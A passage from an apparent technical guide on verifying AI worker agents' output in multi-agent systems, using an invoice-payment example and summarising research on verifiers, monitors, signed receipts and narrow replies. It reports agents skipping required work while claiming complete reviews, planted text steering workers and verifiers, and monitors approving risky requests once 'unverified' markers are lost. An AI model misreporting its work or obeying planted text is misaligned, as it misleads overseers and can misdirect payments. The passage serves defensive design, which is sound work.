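A verifier can be independent of the worker in some respects but not others, and each kind of independence protects against different faults. For example, the checking model in Mallick and colleagues' system runs outside the worker, but if it checked the invoice table, it would have only the worker's figures to check against.

### Ways a verifier can be independent

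Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, sets out several ways in which a reviewer can be independent of whoever produced the work. For the invoices, these matter most:

- **Context:** The verifier has not seen the worker's conversation, so it opens the table without the worker's earlier decision that "date" means the due date.
- **Model:** The verifier is a different model, usually from another company. It may know things the worker doesn't, such as the British order of day and month.
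- **Rank:** The verifier is not subordinate to the worker. The coordinator starts it, writes its instructions and receives its verdict.
- **Account:** The verifier sees the table but not the worker's description of how it made or checked the table.

A check can be independent of the worker in some ways but not others. Suppose the worker sends its table to a fresh session of another company's model, but writes the instructions itself and passes on the verdict. The worker can still ask for a review of only the columns it is sure of. A verifier may also be less effective if it sees earlier verdicts. Song describes a pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later stages could see the earlier conclusions and simply confirmed them.

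A verifier that is independent in all four ways may still use the same evidence as the worker. If a faulty file reader turned a 7 into a 1, another model that reads the extracted text will also see a 1. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats this shared evidence as the central difficulty in verification and recommends that a verifier state what it checked and where, separately from how confident it is.

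Verifiers can also skip work. The same paper cites a study which found that, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped files they should have reviewed. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose that they had skipped files. A verifier should therefore return an evidence packet too.

### A fresh session of the same model

Song compared these arrangements on ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then, in separate sessions, inserted five errors into each, 150 in all. Reviewers searched for the errors under ten conditions, with 90 sessions per condition. Four conditions also used Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, each once with the original request and once without it.

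The study's main score is F1, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the planted errors that the reviewer found, which equals 100% minus the false accept rate. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the earlier example with 40 invoice rows, the check refused ten rows, including six of the eight wrong ones. Its precision was 60%, its recall 75% and its F1 67%. A check that refused all 40 rows would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 20%, which gives an F1 of 33%.

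The reviewers in these results received only the finished work, except for two that stayed in the author's conversation. Song calculated F1 for each session and then averaged the scores, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the other two.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same model, second review in that conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
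| Same model, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

The fresh session scored only 1.5 points above self-review, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only the second review in the same conversation differed significantly from the fresh session, and it did worse. Its prompt told the model that it might have missed something and should focus on parts it had not mentioned before, which may have led it to report faults that did not exist.

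The small benefit of a fresh session is surprising, because Khullar and colleagues found that models were clearly more lenient towards output they had produced in the same conversation. In one of their tests, this leniency made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. The two results may be compatible, because the errors in Song's study came from separate sessions, so the self-reviewer had not introduced them in its own conversation. A worker checking its own mistakes would probably gain more than 1.5 points from a fresh session.

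### Adding a different model

In single reviews, no other model scored significantly higher than the fresh session. When Song combined two reviews, one fresh session and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), significantly more than the 64 (42.7%) found by two fresh sessions of the same model.

The fresh session found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The shared errors were 41% of all those found by either, a measure of overlap called the Jaccard index. Two fresh sessions of the same model overlapped by an average of 52% over all the runs, which suggests that a second session tends to repeat more of the first one's findings than a different model does.

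The two models still missed many of the same errors. The fresh session missed 63% of them and GPT-5.4 missed 57%. If their misses had been independent, the overlap would have been about 36% of all errors (0.63 × 0.57), but it was 43% (65 errors). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share found by at least one reviewer only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

It is also unclear whether the gain came from using a different model or a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work where both comparisons were possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, not a significant difference. A designer with access to a much stronger reviewer might do nearly as well by running it twice.

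The best reviewer varied with the type of work. The fresh session had the highest F1 on code, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the original request. On documents, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and the fresh session scored 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance.

A different model can also reject correct work because it lacks knowledge that the author had. Based on a keyword search, about 9% of the other models' false alarms were of this kind, mostly claims that a feature or tool did not exist. In the invoice example, a verifier might reject an unfamiliar but valid account format.

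### How far to trust these results

The records for the same-model reviews are weaker than those for reviews by other models. They contain no raw model output, because the session that managed the experiment transcribed the results into files. In one run of 30 self-reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run, along with 14 failed sessions with other models, and describes the remaining same-model records as unverified.

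The fresh session's F1 also varied widely between runs, from 37.2% in the first to 25.0% in the second and 23.7% in the third, so a 1.5-point advantage means little. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* reported a significant advantage for fresh sessions, but it used only the first run.

The combined result is somewhat more stable. Depending on which runs Song paired, mixed-model pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of fresh sessions of the same model found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Every mixed-model pair therefore found more errors than every same-model pair, although the pairs reuse the same few runs.

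The matching program may have missed correct findings in the fresh-session reviews, because it looked for Korean keywords and 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English. It also recorded a false alarm when a reviewer found a real fault that nobody had planted. The experiment is a reason to try a mixed pair, but it doesn't provide error rates that apply to other work.

### Verifier gain

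A designer also needs to know how much a verifier improves the results that reach the coordinator. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure this as verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

In the invoice example, 32 of the 40 rows were right (80%). The check accepted 30 rows, of which 28 were right (93.3%), so its gain was 13.3 percentage points. A check that accepts every row has a gain of zero, even if most of the rows are right.

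The gain can also be calculated from the two error rates. If *a* is the worker's accuracy, *r* the false reject rate and *f* the false accept rate, then:

share of accepted answers that are right = a(1 − r) ÷ [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f]

For the invoice rows, this is 0.8 × 0.875 ÷ (0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.25), or 93.3% again.

Verifier gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the worker kept producing new answers until the verifier accepted one. Lu and colleagues tested these estimates with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per question, and found that they became more accurate as the number of attempts grew. But the measure ignores the compute those attempts use, so a verifier that rejects most correct answers can still have a high gain.

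They tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of questions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family (such as two sizes of Llama 3) and answers from other families. When a model judged its own answer, a separate prompt gave it the question and presented the answer as a student's work. Their "self-verification" is therefore closer to a check by a fresh session than to a worker's self-check.

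Models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from judging answers from models in the same family, and most from judging answers from other families. For the stronger families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain from self-verification was close to zero. Qwen3 had already written phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its answers and DeepSeek in 73%, so there may have been few errors left for another check to catch. Verifiers also accepted more of other models' wrong answers when those answers resembled their own.

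Part of this ranking could come from how the study averaged its results. If a strong model gets 90% of its answers right, verification can raise its accuracy by at most 10 points. The other families whose answers it checks include weaker models, which have more room for improvement.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) avoids this problem by looking only at wrong answers to questions about medical images, and it adjusts for how easily verifiers in general accept each model's errors. All six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. This supports using a different model as the verifier, though the size of the benefit probably depends on the task.

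Verification also helped more with mathematics and logic questions than with factual ones. Checking an answer in mathematics or logic can be much easier than finding one.

### When different models make the same mistake

Using another company's model doesn't ensure different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from over 350 models. On one set of results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement must come from wrong options that are more plausible than others, but a verifier that favours the same wrong option will still accept the error.

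More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A better verifier may therefore make fewer errors than the one it replaces, but its remaining errors may be more like the worker's.

More recent results support the same conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers. Among leading models, the correlation between errors was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for models within Google's Gemini family. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open one. However, the open models were less accurate, so a designer who chooses one because it makes different errors will also get more errors.

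A majority vote among many models can still be wrong because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but it was often outvoted.

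Agreement between models is more reliable on some questions than others. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models from different families. They never agreed on a wrong answer across 530 mathematics problems, but they did on six of 198 difficult science questions. Two of the six were not genuine shared errors. The other four came from a shared convention or assumption, such as giving heat per mole when the question required something else.

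Several models might also misread the invoices in the same way, for example by reading 03/04/2026 in the American order or taking the largest figure on a page as the amount due. If the coordinator knows about such a risk, it can specify the correct reading in the assignment, which is more reliable than asking another model.

### The finish gate in StateAct

A verifier can also inspect what the worker changed, without reading its account of the work. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, built such a check for agents that use desktop software. They tested it on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long tasks involving programs such as spreadsheets, calendars and email. All runs used Claude Opus 4.8, so the check was in effect a fresh session of the worker's model.

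The check, called a finish gate, starts when the main agent tries to finish. It receives the exact wording of the task and access to the computer. It can run commands, read files and query web pages, but it can't use the file editor. It doesn't see the main agent's messages, plan or reasons for finishing, or the expected answer.

The gate has to find the actual result in the place the task specifies. It must reject the work if the only evidence of success is in a separate file that the agent created. After a rejection, it sends the agent back to fix the specific fault, up to three times.

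In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The Downloads folder contained a complete copy of the events, but the calendar's own data contained only eight. A verifier that looked at the copy, or at a message that the import was complete, could have passed the work. The gate opened the calendar data, counted the events and rejected the result.

The gate can sometimes find wrong values too. In another task, it worked out the status of 40 sales contacts from the original records and rejected one status that the agent had taken from an outdated record. The agent found a newer email and corrected the entry.

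### Why the gate passed most imperfect work

Of the 108 tasks, 105 reached the gate. Yang and colleagues compared its final verdicts with the benchmark's scores:

| | Gate passed the result | Gate rejected the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result was perfect | 28 | 1 | 29 |
| Result was not perfect | 68 | 8 | 76 |
| Total | 96 | 9 | 105 |

The false accept rate was 68/76, or 89%, while the false reject rate was only 1/29, or about 3%. Eight of the nine rejections were right, but only 28 of the 96 passes (29%) went to perfect results. A coordinator should take a rejection from this gate seriously, but a pass tells it much less. (The benchmark gives partial credit, so many of the imperfect results were still partly right.)

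The gate mostly found structural faults, such as a missing file, an unsaved change or a result in the wrong place. Most of the faults it missed were wrong values or reasoning errors. It had the same sources as the agent and tended to interpret them the same way, so it reached the same wrong answer.

In 14 other tasks, Yang and colleagues judged that a structural check could have caught the agent's fault, such as saving the result in the wrong place. Better instructions or a script might catch these faults without any improvement in the model.

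Repairs had limited success. The gate sent the agent back at least once in 28 tasks, and six of these ended with a perfect result. The other 22 ended with imperfect results, but the gate's final verdict was a rejection for only eight imperfect results in the whole test, so it must have passed at least 14 that were still imperfect after an earlier rejection. Perhaps the agent fixed the fault the gate had flagged but left another, or the gate accepted an inadequate repair. A coordinator shouldn't assume that a result has been more thoroughly checked because it failed once and then passed.

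Even so, the gate seems to have helped. Without it, the share of perfect results fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of about four tasks, and the average partial score fell from 61.6% to 57.5%.

### What to show the verifier, and what it costs

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared self-checks with review by a separate model. They tested seven coding models on selected tasks from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. In some conditions, when the worker tried to finish, the software either asked it to check its work or blocked it from finishing and told it to continue. In others, a cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviewed the work in a fresh context. This critic could run its own tests but was not allowed to change the result, and it returned its findings to the worker for repair.

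The table compares the refusals with the critic. The gains are in percentage points, averaged over the seven models. The costs include repairs and are relative to the same worker with no added check.

| | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench | Cost on Terminal-Bench | Cost on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the worker's attempt to finish (three versions) | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.60 to 1.76 times | 1.48 to 1.56 times |
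| Separate critic (four versions) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 times | 1.00 to 1.04 times |

The critic gave similar or larger gains at a much lower cost. It found faults by trying cases the worker had overlooked. In one task, the worker wrote a pattern to find dates in a log file, tested it, and declared the task complete. The critic then tried a line with the date before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. The worker could use this example to fix the pattern.

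A self-check can also damage finished work. In another task, a worker was asked to recheck its results, and it added test content to the files it was supposed to deliver and left it there. It failed the task, which it had passed without the check.

Zhang and colleagues recommend avoiding all self-checks at completion. This goes too far for the kind described earlier, because they tested general requests to check or continue, not scripts and criteria written for a particular job. A milder request to recheck, made earlier in the run, raised accuracy by 4.8 points on Terminal-Bench at 1.13 times the cost, and by 4.1 points on SWE-bench at 1.20 times the cost. The task sets were also small (31 tasks from Terminal-Bench), and the critic did not help every worker.

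The study doesn't separate the benefit of a fresh context from the benefit of a different model, because the critic had both. In three of the four comparisons, reviews based only on the task's requirements did better than reviews also guided by the worker's claims. Showing the critic the worker's full history helped on Terminal-Bench but gave mixed results on SWE-bench, and it raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the critic the requirements and the worker's changes by default.

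Running more reviews helped a little. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy rose from 62.7% with one critic to 65.8% with four, at 1.33 times the total cost. Four successive rounds with one critic reached 66.1% but cost more. Repeated review made results worse in Song's experiment but improved them here, perhaps because the worker repaired its work between rounds and the critic could test the new version.

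The price of a check depends on which model runs it. Qwen3.7-Plus cost about a sixth as much per input token as the most expensive workers, but twice as much as the cheapest. A fresh session of the worker's own model costs the same per token as the worker. It also has to read the task and files again, whereas a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse earlier computation.

### When the verifier reads what the worker wrote

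A verifier that reads text from the worker can be influenced by it. Confident closing messages misled the transcript judges in Advani's study, and a compromised worker could write such a message on purpose. Hiding the worker's final message removes only one source of influence. A worker could also write "bank details confirmed with supplier" in a table's notes column, or add a script comment telling the verifier to ignore a failed test. The finish gate in StateAct doesn't receive the agent's messages, but it still has to open files that the agent wrote.

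Text in the sources can also steer the verifier. To compare the table with invoice-17, the verifier has to read the planted note that steered the worker. A fresh session of the same model may well respond the same way. A different model may also be vulnerable, since participants in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues steered all 13 models.

The coordinator can limit the damage by giving the verifier read-only access and no tools for scheduling payments. It can also restrict the verdict to row numbers and codes from a fixed list, much as Mallick and colleagues do. Neither measure stops text in an invoice from changing the verdict. A script that compares the bank accounts with the supplier list is safer here, because such text can't make it skip a comparison.

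The table below compares the four kinds of check, based on the results above and on inferences from how each check works. It assumes that the coordinator runs every check except the self-check.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check by the worker | Missing rows, failed saves and wrong formats, if the worker opens the saved file and runs scripts | Misread assignments, many of the worker's own errors, and anything a compromised worker hides | Extra work by the worker: 1.13 to 1.76 times the total cost in the coding tests described above |
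| Fresh session of the same model | Structural faults and skipped work, with less leniency towards the worker's output | Errors that the model would make again from the same sources, and habits it learned in training | A second reading of the task and files at the worker's price |
| Different model | Some of the errors that the worker's model overlooks | Shared conventions and misconceptions, and faults beyond its own ability | 1.00 to 1.25 times the total cost with the cheap critic, plus false alarms about things it does not know |
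| Fixed code | Wrong counts, formats and sums, and mismatches with a trusted list, whatever the worker writes | Faults that nobody wrote a test for, and wrong values that meet every rule | Very little per run, but someone has to write and maintain it for each kind of task |

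## What the coordinator should do with the worker's report

When a worker reports that its self-check passed, the coordinator can't tell from the report alone whether the worker ran every check, misread the results or ran nothing. Before paying anyone from the invoice table, the coordinator has to decide how much of the table to confirm for itself.

### Choosing a response

The coordinator has six main options:

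| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | An error would do little harm, or someone could easily undo it | Nobody finds the errors that the worker missed |
| Spot-check | There are many similar items, and a single error is tolerable | A small sample usually misses a rare error |
| Verify in full | One wrong item could do serious or permanent harm | It costs the most, and the verifier misses some errors too |
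| Send back | The work has a specific fault that the worker can repair | A compromised worker learns what the check looks for |
| Reassign | The worker lacks a tool, or the coordinator doubts its honesty | The new worker repeats some of the work |
| Ask a person | The decision needs authority or information that no agent has | People are slow, and may stop looking closely if asked too often |

How much the coordinator should check depends mainly on how much harm accepting a wrong result would do and whether anyone could undo it. If the worker's table feeds a draft budget, a spot-check is enough, because someone can correct a misread amount later. If the coordinator uses the table to pay suppliers, it should check every bank account, even if the worker reports that they all match, because money sent to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

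In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into software for running agents. The software checks what a tool can access to determine whether it could undo the tool's effects. An agent can edit its own files without review because the software saves the old version first. It can also take some irreversible actions without review if a person has limited their scope in advance, for instance by listing the websites it may contact. By default, every other action goes to a reviewer.

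The exception for limited reach would be risky for payments. A tool that can pay only approved suppliers can still pay £9,000 on a £900 invoice, so the coordinator should consider the amount as well as the recipient.

The coordinator can sometimes postpone the decision. Other workers can start sorting the table by supplier while a verifier reads the invoices, as long as nobody schedules a payment. The coordinator then needs to record which later results depend on the table, so it can withdraw them if the verifier finds a fault.

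The coordinator can send work back to the same worker to fix a missing column or a wrong date format, but the three damaged invoices should go to a worker with a better reader. The coordinator should also reassign the job if it suspects dishonesty, without revealing which comparison exposed the fault. The trials with a malicious worker showed that an attacker may want this transfer, so the replacement should have only the permissions it needs to read invoices.

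### When to ask a person

In L3M, a reviewer model reads the agent's proposed action and the reason for it, and may suggest a safer way to do the same work. The agent can accept the suggestion, withdraw the action or defend it. The software asks a person to decide only if the reviewer still objects after the defence. In an unattended session, the software instead rejects the action by default.

Asking a person only when the two models disagree saves attention for the disputed cases, but no person sees an action that the reviewer wrongly approves. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's written reason can leave out where a value came from. For a payment to a new bank account, the coordinator should ask a person even if both models agree.

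Asking a person about everything doesn't work either. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that when far more decisions need approval than a person can properly understand in the time available, the person keeps approving but relies on signals such as "all checks passed". The log records the same approval whether or not the person looked at the work. More automated checks can make this worse, because they add reassuring signals without giving the person more time.

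The claim that review collapses at a threshold, rather than declining gradually, is an assumption unsupported by measurements. But a person who needs ten minutes to review a table can review only 48 in an eight-hour day. If the coordinator sends 1,000 tables that day, the person has about 29 seconds for each.

The person should get a specific question and the original evidence. For example, a person can settle this with a phone call: "The account on Invoice-17 differs from the one in our supplier list. Has the supplier confirmed the change?" For routine tables, Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making someone responsible for a whole batch or for the system. That person could set the rules and inspect a sample instead of approving each table.

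### How "not checked" disappears

A coordinator with dozens of reports may summarise them or store short notes for later. In July 2026, Hu measured what happens when such a note keeps a claim but omits that nobody verified it (*Silence Is Endorsement*).

Hu wrote 40 requests that would be acceptable only with proper authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a company dashboard. Models acting as safety monitors approved or refused each one. The monitor's notes included the claim "this action is authorized" in one of three forms: marked as unverified and attributed to another agent, stated on its own, or marked as verified.

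Five of the 11 monitors responded strongly to the marker:

| Monitor | Approved with "unverified" | Approved with no status | Approved with "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

The approval rate was 55 percentage points higher without a status than with the marker for Llama-3.1-8B, and 89 points higher for Qwen2.5-14B. These two monitors treated a claim with no status almost exactly like a verified one. The other six approved between 65% and 100% of the requests even with the marker, so it offered little protection there.

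Ordinary processing removes the unverified marker even without an attacker. Models that summarised the notes lost it in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and models that shortened notes for storage lost it in 36% to 90%. Hu then had one model summarise the note, another compress it for memory and a third make the decision. Approval of risky requests rose from 0–5% to 57–81%, depending on the monitor.

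A better summariser helped only a little. It kept some wording about verification in 98% of cases, up from 59%, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky requests. The summaries tended to state the authorisation as fact and put "Verification not available" at the end, where it no longer clearly referred to that claim.

Instructing the monitors to require explicit verification removed the effect for two models and increased it for a third. Llama-3.1-8B became so cautious that it refused nearly all the harmless requests, even with verified authorisation.

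Most of these monitors were small models, and a current coordinator may read its notes more carefully. The study also concerns permission for an action, not the accuracy of a table. Still, a coordinator that reads "37 amounts extracted" in its own notes cannot tell that the worker compared only ten of them with the invoices.

### A status that survives every summary

The results suggest that software should store the "not checked" status in a separate field and copy it unchanged whenever a model summarizes or rewrites the text. Otherwise, a model may drop the status when it rewrites a sentence, and the next model may not notice that it is missing.

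Each claim needs its own status, because the worker may have checked some parts of the table and not others. After the coordinator has run its scripts on the evidence packet, its record might look like this:

| Claim | Status | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| The table has 37 rows for 40 files | Checked | Coordinator's script |
| Every bank account is on the supplier list | Checked | Coordinator's script |
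| The amounts in ten sampled rows match the invoices | Claimed | Worker |
| The amounts in the other 27 rows match the invoices | Not checked | Nobody |

The coordinator should treat a blank status as "not checked". When it combines claims, it should give the result the weakest status among them. The sum of all 37 amounts is therefore "not checked" because 27 of them are unconfirmed, even though a script added them up correctly.

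Recording who made a claim does not replace this field. In Hu's test, Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of the risky requests with the marker "unverified" and 87% when it was replaced with "requester-reported".

The software should also act on the status. In Hu's tests, the marker made monitors refuse harmless requests as well as risky ones, so it made them more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. A fixed rule, such as "no payment while any amount is not checked", doesn't depend on how a model interprets a warning. Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim, but did not build or test such a system.

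### Completion records that only the coordinator can write

A status field is of little use if the worker can mark it "checked" itself. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses two records of progress. The worker uses the first to report what it claims to have done, and only the coordinator can write to the second, which determines whether the next stage may begin.

Before the coordinator updates its record, a fixed program examines the files the worker produced and ignores the worker's own account of its checks. If something is missing, the coordinator reruns the stage with a list of the missing items added to the instructions. After a set number of retries, it stops and records a failure. The worker receives only the instructions and tools for the current stage, so it can't skip ahead.

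In the invoice example, the worker could mark the job "complete" in its own record, but the job would stay open in the coordinator's record until the program had compared the saved table with the file list. Software that schedules payments would read only the coordinator's record.

The evidence for StateGate comes from one task, a search for a hidden security fault in a program. The agent using StateGate found the fault, while agents under three other arrangements missed it. One of those arrangements relied on the agent's own account of its work within each stage. That agent converted 25,232 files into readable code but analysed only 19 of them. The agent using StateGate converted 178 files and analysed them all.

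Huang, Fu and colleagues also offer a proof that the worker always completes the required steps, however long its instructions are. The proof assumes that the checking program never makes a mistake, and "complete" means only that the program found the required evidence, which a worker could still invent. The researchers argue that faking the files would take too much effort to be worthwhile. That may be true for a long security analysis, but inventing three invoice rows takes little effort.

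### Signed receipts

If the coordinator cannot run a check itself, for example because the check needs another machine, it needs evidence that the check ran on the table it is about to accept. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) describes a software production system that uses signed receipts for this purpose.

A host outside the worker's environment runs the checks and signs the result with a key the worker doesn't have. This signed receipt identifies the task, the project, the version of the code the worker started from, the exact files checked and the environment in which the checks ran. It expires within an hour.

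The program that ran the check signs the receipt, so the worker can deliver it but cannot change it the way it could change a log it signed itself.

In Hua's tests, the system accepted an unaltered receipt and rejected receipts that had been altered, had expired or had the wrong key, as well as receipts for a different task, a different environment or code that had changed since the check. A coordinator could use the same method for the invoices. The receipt would contain hashes of the table and the invoice folder, and the coordinator would recompute both just before paying to see whether either had changed since the check.

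Hua acknowledges several limits. The checks and the publishing software run on the same virtual machine under the same user account, so someone who took over that account could bypass the receipts. The checks also run code that the worker wrote, and the system's records do not explain how it keeps that code away from the signing key. No test had an agent try to reach the key or the checking host. Hua has no data on whether receipts reduce the number of wrong results that pass.

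A receipt's listed contents also omit the version of the checks. If a designer added a supplier-list comparison at noon, a receipt from 11:45 might still be valid even though nobody had made that comparison. Hua describes a similar system, Proof-or-Stop, that ties its receipts to the rules and commands used as well as the files. A coordinator should require the same of a worker's receipts.

### Narrow replies

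Receipts and completion records protect the result of a check. The coordinator may also need protection from the text of the worker's report, because a worker that has read a planted instruction can repeat it there. The strictest protection is to make the worker choose from a few fixed answers.

L3M's example is an agent that handles reports of software faults, which anyone on the internet can write. The agent never reads the reports itself. A fixed program gives each one to a new worker that has no project files or network access, with the question "does this report a regression in the parser?" (has something in this part of the software stopped working?). The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply, a crash or a timeout as "unclear". It then discards the worker.

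A planted instruction can take over the worker completely and still change only which of the three words the agent receives. The limit on the information in one reply is:

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits

This assumes the agent learns nothing from anything else, such as how long the reply took. The limit also applies to each reply separately, so forty replies could carry 63 bits, more than the 27 needed for an eight-digit account number. An attacker would struggle to use this capacity, because the coordinator treats each word only as the answer to its own question.

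A narrow reply, such as "yes" or "no", prevents the worker from giving the coordinator new instructions, but it doesn't make the answer true. As Eisenach and colleagues put it, "a wrong *no* is still wrong". If "yes" releases a payment, an attacker only has to get the worker to say "yes".

Limiting the worker to a fixed set of answers loses anything it noticed that doesn't fit them. "Unclear" could mean a damaged file, a timeout, two totals on one page or an attack, and each calls for a different response. If the coordinator asks only whether the amount is correct, an honest worker can't mention that the invoice looks like a duplicate. Mallick and colleagues' comparison gives some idea of how much this loss matters. On two of their three models, replacing prose with 13 failure codes cut successes by ten percentage points in trials without an attacker.

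An invoice worker has to return names, dates and amounts, so three words are not enough. A designer can still keep the worker's output away from the coordinator's model. The worker returns the account number to a script, which accepts only digits, compares them with the supplier list and gives the coordinator "match", "no match" or "unreadable". If a planted note makes the worker return an attacker's account, the script returns "no match". If the worker returns the listed account instead of the one on the invoice, the money goes to the real supplier. The coordinator can't tell when a supplier has changed banks, so a person should look at every "no match".

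### Labels on workers

The coordinator should also avoid trusting a report because of the name attached to it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave each coordinator four workers, one of which had a risky goal. They varied the labels describing the workers' models, including whether a worker came from the coordinator's own model family.

Coordinators obtained the risky worker's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. In the study's examples, the models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

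When another worker's evidence contradicted the risky response, coordinators still acted on that response in 72% of cases on average. In tasks where all four workers replied and contrary evidence arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% of cases when the coordinator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% when it changed course afterwards.

The researchers then tried hiding the labels, with one model as coordinator in three agent frameworks. This improved 20 of 24 measures, although the harm remaining at the end rose slightly in two of the frameworks. Proving that the labels were genuine increased this remaining harm in all three. A genuine label shows which model did the work but not whether the work is right, and it may lead the coordinator to check the work less closely.

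A coordinator can call its workers A, B, C and D when it compares their reports. The surrounding software can keep the model names, which it needs to choose a verifier from another company.

### A worked example with 1,000 handoffs

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a coordinator receives 1,000 tables, of which 100 contain mistakes by honest workers and another ten are wrong and come from compromised workers. The self-check catches 30 of the honest mistakes and none of the compromised tables. An independent verifier catches 50 of the honest mistakes and six of the compromised tables. For simplicity, neither check rejects a correct table.

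The benefit of both checks depends on how much their misses overlap. If the misses are independent, the self-check leaves 70 honest mistakes and the verifier misses half of those, leaving 35. If the verifier already finds everything the self-check finds, the self-check adds nothing and 50 remain.

The last column assigns invented costs of £100 to an honest mistake and £10,000 to a compromised table:

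| Checks | Honest mistakes accepted | Compromised tables accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | £110,000 |
| Self-check only | 70 | 10 | £107,000 |
| Verifier only | 50 | 4 | £45,000 |
| Both, with independent misses | 35 | 4 | £43,500 |
| Both, if the verifier finds everything the self-check finds | 50 | 4 | £45,000 |

The self-check alone prevents 27% of the wrong acceptances but less than 3% of the harm they cause, so a designer who counted only errors would greatly overestimate its protection. It may still be worthwhile, because it can prevent 15 honest mistakes that the verifier would miss.

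Between 35 and 50 honest mistakes probably remain if both checks are models rereading the same invoices, since models tend to miss the same errors. Fewer could remain if the checks look for different things. For example, if the self-check finds only missing rows and the verifier finds only wrong amounts, together they catch 80 mistakes and leave 20.

### Which handoffs to verify

Now suppose 30 tables failed the self-check and the coordinator can verify only 200 of the 970 that passed. Those 970 tables include 70 with honest mistakes and all ten compromised tables. If the coordinator chooses at random, it can expect to select about 14 tables with honest mistakes and two compromised ones. With the same independent verifier, it would catch about seven of the honest mistakes and one compromised table.

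The coordinator can do better by first verifying the tables that could do the most harm. Suppose 200 tables change a supplier's bank account or add a new supplier, and eight of the ten compromised tables are among them because an attacker can gain the most from those changes. Verifying those 200 would catch about five compromised tables. If honest mistakes are spread evenly across all the tables, it would still catch about seven mistakes.

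In general, a check on one table is worth roughly:

chance that the table is wrong × chance that the verifier notices × harm prevented − cost of the check

Where the verifier sometimes rejects correct work, the coordinator should also subtract the expected cost of redoing it.

The worker's own confidence is a poor estimate of the first of these chances. An honest worker's doubts can point to mistakes, but a compromised worker can claim to have none. If the coordinator verified only the tables whose workers expressed doubt, an attacker could avoid every check.

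Agreement among several workers can mislead the coordinator too. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates when it helps to check close votes first. In its model, nine workers answer a yes-or-no question and the majority decides. Each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases all nine rely on the same misleading evidence and are wrong much more often. The coordinator can send about a quarter of the cases to a verifier that is wrong 2% of the time.

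The results are the share of final answers that are wrong:

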